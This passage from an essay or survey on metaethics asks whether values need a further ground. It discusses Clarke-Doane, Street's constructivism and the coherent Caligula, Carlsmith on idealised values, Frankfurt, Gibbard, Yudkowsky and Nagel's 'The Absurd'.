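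Eklund also considers a proposal based on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's "last ought before action". When someone knows all the facts and asks what to do, she can put her question as "What ought I to do?" Perhaps nobody could think about what to do without a concept with this role. Eklund answers that even if everyone needs such a concept, it doesn't follow that everyone's concept applies to the same actions.

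The British philosopher R. M. Hare described the role of moral judgements in more detail. He thought that they guide action, apply equally to all similar cases, and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. If the derivation worked, anyone who made moral judgements would be committed to promoting good consequences. But we could still ask why we should make judgements with exactly those features rather than slightly different ones. Eklund concludes that expressivists have no solution to this problem that isn't also available to other philosophers.

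### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding

Moore argued that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, such as being pleasant, we can still ask whether things with that property are good. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has a new version of this argument, in which the question of what to do stays open even after we know the moral facts. The man whose friend cheated him may know that he ought to let it go and that he ought* to fight, and still have to decide what to do.

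According to Lau, Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that no fact, normative or otherwise, can settle this. Deliberation about what to do ends in an intention, and intentions, unlike beliefs, are not true or false. Clarke-Doane also concludes that realism and objectivity, which many philosophers treat as the same thing, are in tension. If there are facts about what we ought to do and equally good facts about what we ought* to do, realism is true of both, but these facts do not answer the man's practical question.

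Lau disagrees and argues that facts settle practical questions all the time. When a virtuous person discovers that an action is right, she stops deliberating and does it. This is true, but she already wanted to do what was right, just as the person at the fridge already wanted ice cream. Clarke-Doane can accept both examples and say that the facts settled the question only because of what these people wanted.

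The difference between intentions and beliefs may also matter less than it seems. An intention can't be false, but it can be one that a person ought not to have. If there were only one kind of ought, the man could discover that he ought not to intend to fight, and it would be odd for him to insist that he still had no answer. He can insist that he has no answer if he also knows that he ought* to intend to fight. So the argument seems to depend on "ought" having a rival, and not just on what intentions are.

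This supports Eklund's claim in *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020) that Clarke-Doane's challenge is in effect the one Eklund had already presented in his own book. He thinks Clarke-Doane takes too little notice of the problems with supposing that there are many equally good sets of normative facts. For instance, if the role of "ought" determines which actions it applies to, the duellists' "ought*" is impossible, and the man has only one set of facts to go by.

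In his 2026 paper, Eklund considers a more limited expressivism that Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg favour. On this view, statements about what we ought to do may describe facts, but we answer the question "What to do?" by making a decision. This would explain why something seems to remain open even after the man has learned all the facts. Eklund leaves open whether the view is correct. He also mentions that "what to do" might have a rival of its own, "what to do*", in which case the problem would start again.

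Even if there is no such rival, the man may find this answer disappointing. He already knew that he had to decide, and was asking whether one decision would be better than the other. It may be better to let the matter go but better* to fight.

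## Whether values can do without a further ground

Some philosophers think that the man whose friend cheated him at cards is asking for a further ground that nobody could have. On their view, people's values rest only on the fact that people value things, and this is no reason to think less of those values.

In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn argues against the view that things get their value from our valuing them by asking whether the valuing is itself valuable. If it is not, McGinn finds it hard to see how it could make anything else valuable. If it is, someone must value the valuing, and the same question arises again. But children playing tag can make a tree stump "home" by treating it as home, even though their treatment of it is not itself home. McGinn has to claim that value is different and can only come from something that already has it, which defenders of the view deny.

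### The standpoint of someone who values things

Street's argument about natural selection led her to reject realism in favour of a form of constructivism. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) defines the view in terms of the practical standpoint. As Schwartz and Velasco (2019) put it, a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, that of someone who already values things. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes a more exact definition from 2008, on which the fact that X is a reason for a person to do Y consists in the fact that her judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.

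People can still be wrong about their reasons. Suppose a gardener wants above all to keep her roses alive, and doesn't know that there is weedkiller in her watering can. She sees no reason to put the can down, but her own judgement that the roses matter, combined with the facts, implies that she has one.

She can also ask whether the roses are worth the trouble, and answer by thinking about her back, her other interests and the neighbours who enjoy the garden. But if she sets all her values aside and asks whether she has a reason to value anything, her question is no longer a real one, according to Street. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a master's dissertation, quotes Street's description of this as "robbing the question of the standards that could make the question make sense". It is like asking whether a tower is taller without saying taller than what. The dissertation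 reports that, for the same reason, Street thinks the value of humanity cannot end Korsgaard's series of questions about which identities to keep.

The question is ill-formed only if people's values supply the only standards. Realists think there are others, so they find the question clear. They also think, contrary to Silverstein, that we can ask for reasons from outside agency. Street therefore has to refute realism before she can dismiss the question.

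She also says that she relies on no value judgement of her own, only on what we would recognise as a case of valuing. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a class handout, sets out her reasoning in four steps, which amount to this:

1. Nobody can judge, in full awareness, that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, that flying is the only way, and that she has no reason at all to board a plane.
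2. So if a woman judges that she must get to Rome at once, and flying is in fact the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to board a plane, whether or not she knows it.
3. This means that the judgement "I have a reason to board a plane" withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. So she has a reason to board a plane.

The first three steps work equally well if her judgement is about her brother. If she thinks that he must get to Rome at once, then in her view he has a reason to fly. But he may have no such reason, because she may be wrong about what he ought to do. The fourth step therefore needs the further claim that a person's own judgements settle what she herself has reason to do. *Applications in Metaethics* classes this as a substantive normative assumption.

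A similar assumption arises when someone's values conflict. Beth thinks she must eat a bowl of chilli, and also that she must live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the deeper judgement takes priority, and measures depth by how strongly Beth holds a judgement and how central it is to everything else she values. Street defends this by saying that we are asking about Beth's reasons, and that Beth is, in an important sense, her strongest and most central values. But even if Beth is those values, it is a further judgement that who she is decides what she ought to do.

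This objection seems right, so Street still needs a starting point. A devout man may judge that God's commands give people reasons whatever they value, and his other judgements may support this one. His case counts against the reply that Street's principle follows from everyone's standpoint. Guardo finds a related inconsistency between Street's claim that constructivism is true relative to every possible point of view and her constructivism about reasons for belief.

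### A coherent Caligula

The best-known test of Street's view is an example she takes from Gibbard, a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, he has made no error of reasoning, and nothing else he cares about counts against torture. On Street's view, he has a reason to torture people, because the judgement that he should do so withstands scrutiny from his standpoint.

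Critics treat this as a refutation, because they are more certain that Caligula has a reason to spare his victims than they could be of any theory about what reasons are. Street accepts the conclusion, but her view doesn't require anyone else to respect Caligula's standpoint. People who care about his victims can call him vicious, and their own values give them excellent reasons to lock him up.

Our conviction that the torturer has a reason to stop may come partly from the cruel people we know about. A real torturer usually also wants to be admired, fears revenge, or loves someone who could have been his victim, so his own values give him some reason to stop. The example rules all this out, which may make its torturer hard to imagine. Still, many people will remain convinced that even he has a reason to stop. They can give up the theory to keep that judgement, as Nora did in the case of the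 despised husband.

Parfit's counterexample is a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what he will suffer on any future Tuesday, so he would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain the day after. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's interpretations of him, in which his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the painful operation he arranged. A constructivist can then object that he will condemn his own indifference, but on Monday he doesn't care what he will think on Tuesday. According to Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Parfit thought one of the main weaknesses of subjectivism, which ties a person's reasons to her own attitudes, was its failure to account for our intuitions about future reasons.

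Korsgaard would say that Caligula isn't coherent, because using practical reason commits him to the categorical imperative. Walden contrasts her position with Street's view that practical reason by itself commits people to very little. Dale Dorsey seeks a middle way by basing reasons on the evaluative nature of humanity, so that one man's odd values do not exempt him from those reasons. The Edinburgh dissertation objects that Caligula can ask why humanity's nature should matter to him. It proposes instead that all human beings share one fundamental value, a vision of goodness, and lists widespread disagreement as the weakness of this claim. If someone like Caligula could exist, he would be a counterexample to this claim.

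### What an ideal version of oneself would value

Many people who reject realism still want to allow that someone can be mistaken about his terminal values. A man may devote himself to a cause and then discover that he only wanted to impress a friend who supported it. We would naturally say that the cause never really mattered to him, because he would have dropped it if he had understood himself better. Joe Carlsmith examines a general version of this idea, which has been something like his best guess. On this view, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the facts, imagining them vividly and removing inconsistencies.

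This view differs from realism on what makes things valuable. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, since she would have learned the facts about value. On the view Carlsmith examines, there are no such facts to learn, and things are valuable for her because she would value them if she were fully informed.

It is hard to say which process of idealisation counts. If a machine's goal of making paperclips were stored in one part of its memory, we could improve its knowledge without changing the goal. People's values aren't stored separately like this. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. We can identify the ideal judge of the time by checking who gets the time right, but we can't choose the ideal process for values this way, because its output is what makes the values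 right.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process. One is to look for one that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, and the most plausible candidate is full information. A being that knew everything would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. Carlsmith imagines that such a version of himself recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of reflected light, which are probably not conscious, and cannot explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. Filling the world with happy puppies seems safer. He would value the patterns if he went through the process, but he can still wonder whether it would show him something precious or turn him into someone else.

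The order of events may matter too. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it first might end up with different values from one who read it last. If an altruist never reads it, it is unclear whether she has avoided brainwashing or missed an insight. More information doesn't settle this, since she may know exactly how the novel would change her values and still not know which it is.

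A person could instead use the process of reflection she now favours. But she may be torn between several, and it is unclear why her opinions about processes should overrule her other values. If she approves of a method and then learns that it would make her stop caring about her sister, she may reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. Someone else may favour a process that fixes his beliefs early and keeps him permanently ignorant.

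The remaining option is to use the process she would favour if she were idealised. This is circular, because we need to know how to idealise her before we can find out what she would favour. Requiring only that people approve of the process after going through it is too weak a test, since brainwashing can pass it: its victims may be grateful. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop adding layers of checking. If ten copies of him reflecting for a thousand years are good, a hundred copies would seem to be better.

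Different processes might lead to the same values, or at least agree on a good deal. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can still say that doing so would be a mistake for him. This sensible reply probably covers most of the errors people worry about in practice, but it gives a hedonist and a lover of honour no assurance that their ideal selves would agree.

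Carlsmith concludes that an imaginary self is at most an adviser, and that each person must decide how far to listen. A friend was upset that his ideal self might turn out to be a monster, and Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject it. On this view, some choices create a person's values without having to match anything. He admits that he has no full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary, but says it differs from picking between two identical tins of soup because the person choosing is not indifferent.

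### What a person cannot help caring about

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt met a similar regress when he tried to say which of a person's desires are truly their own. In 1971 he distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his will, because he identifies with his second-order desire. But a second-order desire is still a desire. If a desire needs the support of a second to count as his own, the second may need the support of a third, and so on. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that desires gain no special authority by being about other desires.

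Frankfurt thought that a decisive commitment could end the series. He later compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a bill twice can stop without being arbitrary, even though he could keep checking forever, if he is confident that he would keep getting the same total. The comparison explains why a person may stop asking, but the bill has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it. If nothing outside the addict's desires determines which he ought to have, he can be confident only that he won't change his mind.

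In later work Frankfurt relied more on what people cannot help caring about. In one of his examples, a mother decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes she finds she can't do it. The limit is in her will, but she may not want to be without it, whereas the addict would gladly be free of his craving. Frankfurt argued in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't come from noticing how valuable the children are. He thought people deciding how to live should start from the factual question of what they do care about. They can't start by finding out what deserves to be cared about, because they have no way to judge that without already caring about something.

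Frankfurt's account describes many lives well, and it explains why an ungrounded value need not be a whim. As a justification, it has the weakness that Enoch found in constitutivism. Following Williams and Korsgaard, Tanyi (2017) argues in *Norm-expressivism and regress* that no norm can require people to do what they cannot fail to do. Frankfurt could answer that the mother can fail to do what love requires, for instance by being careless, even if she can't stop loving. But a torturer may be just as unable, and just as unwilling, to stop enjoying cruelty, and Frankfurt accepted that someone can be wholeheartedly wicked.

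### Norms for accepting norms

Tanyi argues that Gibbard's expressivism also faces a regress. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard held that someone who calls a thing a reason expresses her acceptance of norms that prescribe giving it weight. These norms are commands, such as "Take any means that would fulfil your desires!", so they are neither true nor false.

Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to someone else. Many obeyed, though they thought it was wrong. They accepted a norm against harming people, but were more strongly moved by a norm of following instructions, which they had absorbed without accepting.

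Tanyi takes this to mean that people accept a norm only if they regard it as justified. Gibbard looked for the justification in higher-order norms. Some of these say how to recognise a good norm, for example by asking what one would accept in a calm hour after considering all the arguments. Others say what norms are for, such as adding to the sense of meaning in life. But these are norms as well, and Tanyi argues that nothing available to Gibbard could justify them:

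- *A chain that nobody sees to the end.* A norm might be justified by its place in an infinite series, as a theorem belongs to geometry before anyone proves it. But someone who asks whether to follow a norm wants an answer she can understand and use.
- *A norm that nobody can intelligibly question.* Such a norm would probably say too little. Telling a hunter to go after "the quarry" doesn't help him until he knows which animal that is.
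- *The cost of refusing.* Gibbard says that anyone who rejects consistency has left the discussion. But a critic may reject Gibbard's account of norms because she is looking for a better one.
- *A loop.* Linda Radzik proposes two norms that support each other. One tells people to accept the norms they would endorse on reflection, and the other tells them to accept the norms of reflection they already use. This is no use to someone who distrusts the way he reflects.

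These replies fail if their purpose is to satisfy a determined doubter, but Gibbard may not need to satisfy one. He allowed that people accept some norms without doubting them or citing anything in their support, even when challenged. Milgram's subjects could tell which norm they accepted by what they would sincerely defend in free discussion, and they did not need to reach the end of a series to do so. Tanyi still objects that calling something a reason implies that we could be wrong about it. Gibbard can say that people are wrong when their norms fail by higher-order norms that he accepts, but there is no higher norm by which the highest norms could be wrong.

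Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, agrees that Humean expressivism faces a regress of justification. He combines expressivism with a Kantian argument from our inescapable nature as agents. The argument would supply the missing standard, but he would then have to answer the objections to constitutivism.

### A mind already in motion

Yudkowsky reaches a related conclusion by considering how minds work. "Created Already in Motion" (2008) begins with the puzzle of Korsgaard's George, who needed more than extra premises to reach a conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner must also have a process that makes the inference. A rock has no such process, so writing premises on it could not convince it of anything.

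The same is true of action. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that believes pulling a toddler off the railway track is "fuzzle", a word he made up. The mind can draw every conclusion that follows from this belief and still leave the child on the track, unless it is built so that judging an action fuzzle leads it to act. Adding the belief that one should do what is fuzzle doesn't help if beliefs about what one should do don't lead it to act either. He concludes that a mind has to be created already in motion, with some dispositions it did not get from argument.

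This seems undeniable as a claim about minds, and it rules out an argument that would persuade every possible mind, which some people may want when they ask for a justification. We don't demand such arguments elsewhere. A proof in geometry is no worse because a rock, or a man who can't follow it, doesn't accept it. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute realism. If the toddler's danger is a reason to pull her off the track, it remains one whether or not a given mind responds to it. But he does show that a person who finds dispositions at the bottom of her values has found something every thinking being must have, including any being that had correctly grasped an independent truth.

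### No reason for it, a reason against it, or free to change it

People often call a value without a further ground "arbitrary". The word covers three situations, and only the last two would normally trouble anyone.

Someone may have *no reason for* a value, like Hume's man, who can't say why he hates pain. Someone may have *a reason against* a value, like the woman whose vanity makes her dishonest. Or someone may be *free to change* a value whenever he likes, as a man buying a raffle ticket may take any number because no number is better than another.

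If a man can give no reason for hating pain, it doesn't follow that he has a reason against hating it, and it would be strange for him to try to stop on those grounds. Nor does it follow that he can change what he values at will. He can't decide to start liking pain, and the mother in Frankfurt's example could not stop loving her child even when she thought she should act as if she had. People do have some control over what they will come to value, for instance by taking up nursing or avoiding a novel, but they usually exercise it for the sake of something else they value.

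However, being unable to change a value does not justify it. The stamp machine, for example, cannot easily be talked out of pursuing stamps. A person may also feel that her values are arbitrary because she would have had different ones if she had grown up elsewhere. This raises the same worry as natural selection did, mainly for realists, who believe there is an independent truth about value that her upbringing could have made her miss.

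Concluding that an ungrounded value is worthless requires the premise that a thing has value only if some further thing gives it value. Since a terminal value is one that doesn't depend on a further value, this premise simply assumes that there are no terminal values. A sceptic in the style of Sextus Empiricus avoids this mistake by suspending judgement. But someone who decides that friendship is worthless because they can't prove its worth has made a judgement, and needs to justify it as much as someone who says friendship is good.

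### Nagel on the absurd

Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971) examines several bad arguments for the conclusion that nothing we do matters. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that if so, then by the same token nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

Another argument is that every activity serves some later one and that death cuts the series off, so the whole series has no point. Nagel answers that chains of justification end many times within a life. It is reasonable to take an aspirin for a headache, to visit an exhibition by a painter one admires, or to stop a child from touching a hot stove, and none of these needs a larger purpose. If everything had to be justified by something outside itself, a larger purpose would need outside justification too. Some larger purposes also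 would not help. If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food because they liked the taste of human flesh, we would know what our lives were for, but this would hardly make our lives more worthwhile.

Nagel still thinks that life is absurd. People cannot help taking their lives seriously, but they can step back and see that their standards rest on habits and responses they could not defend without circularity. They return to their lives and take them as seriously as before. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse can't step back. Nagel compares this to the way people may find scepticism about the external world unanswerable and yet not live by it.

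Thomas Nagel ends "The Absurd" by observing that if there is no reason to believe that anything matters, then that doesn't matter either, so we can meet our situation with irony instead of heroism or despair. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the absence of value is a tragedy, since a tragedy has to be bad, and nothing is bad if nothing matters. It gives nobody a reason to be cheerful, because if nothing matters, calm is no more appropriate than despair. The person may insist that it matters to her whether her life has a point. That is probably true, but then she cares about at least one thing, and she can ask what else she cares about.

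### Whether the torturer is mistaken

A realist can accept most of this and say that it proves too much. Caligula may recognise no reason against his love of torture. He cannot help caring about it and doesn't want to stop. His explanations of what he does end within his life, at the pleasure of watching someone suffer. If these facts are enough to make a decent person's values acceptable without a further ground, they do the same for his. The realist says that the victims' pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, whatever he values, and that he is wrong to think otherwise.

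Constructivists can reply that Caligula ought to stop *by our standards*. Carlsmith considers uses of "should" that would make "Caligula should stop" simply true when we say it, but thinks they do not change the underlying picture. Caligula could use the word the same way and truly say that he should carry on.

The realist's claim would not change Caligula's behaviour, because he could ask, as Korsgaard does, why he should care about such a fact. Nor can we use the claim to find out which side is right, since a community that admired cruelty could call its own values facts. But on the realist's view, Caligula can be in error and not just opposed to us. A victim who tells him "You have no reason to do this to me" means more than that she objects. What she says is false if Street is right, but may be true if the realist is right, although she may have no way to convince Caligula of it.
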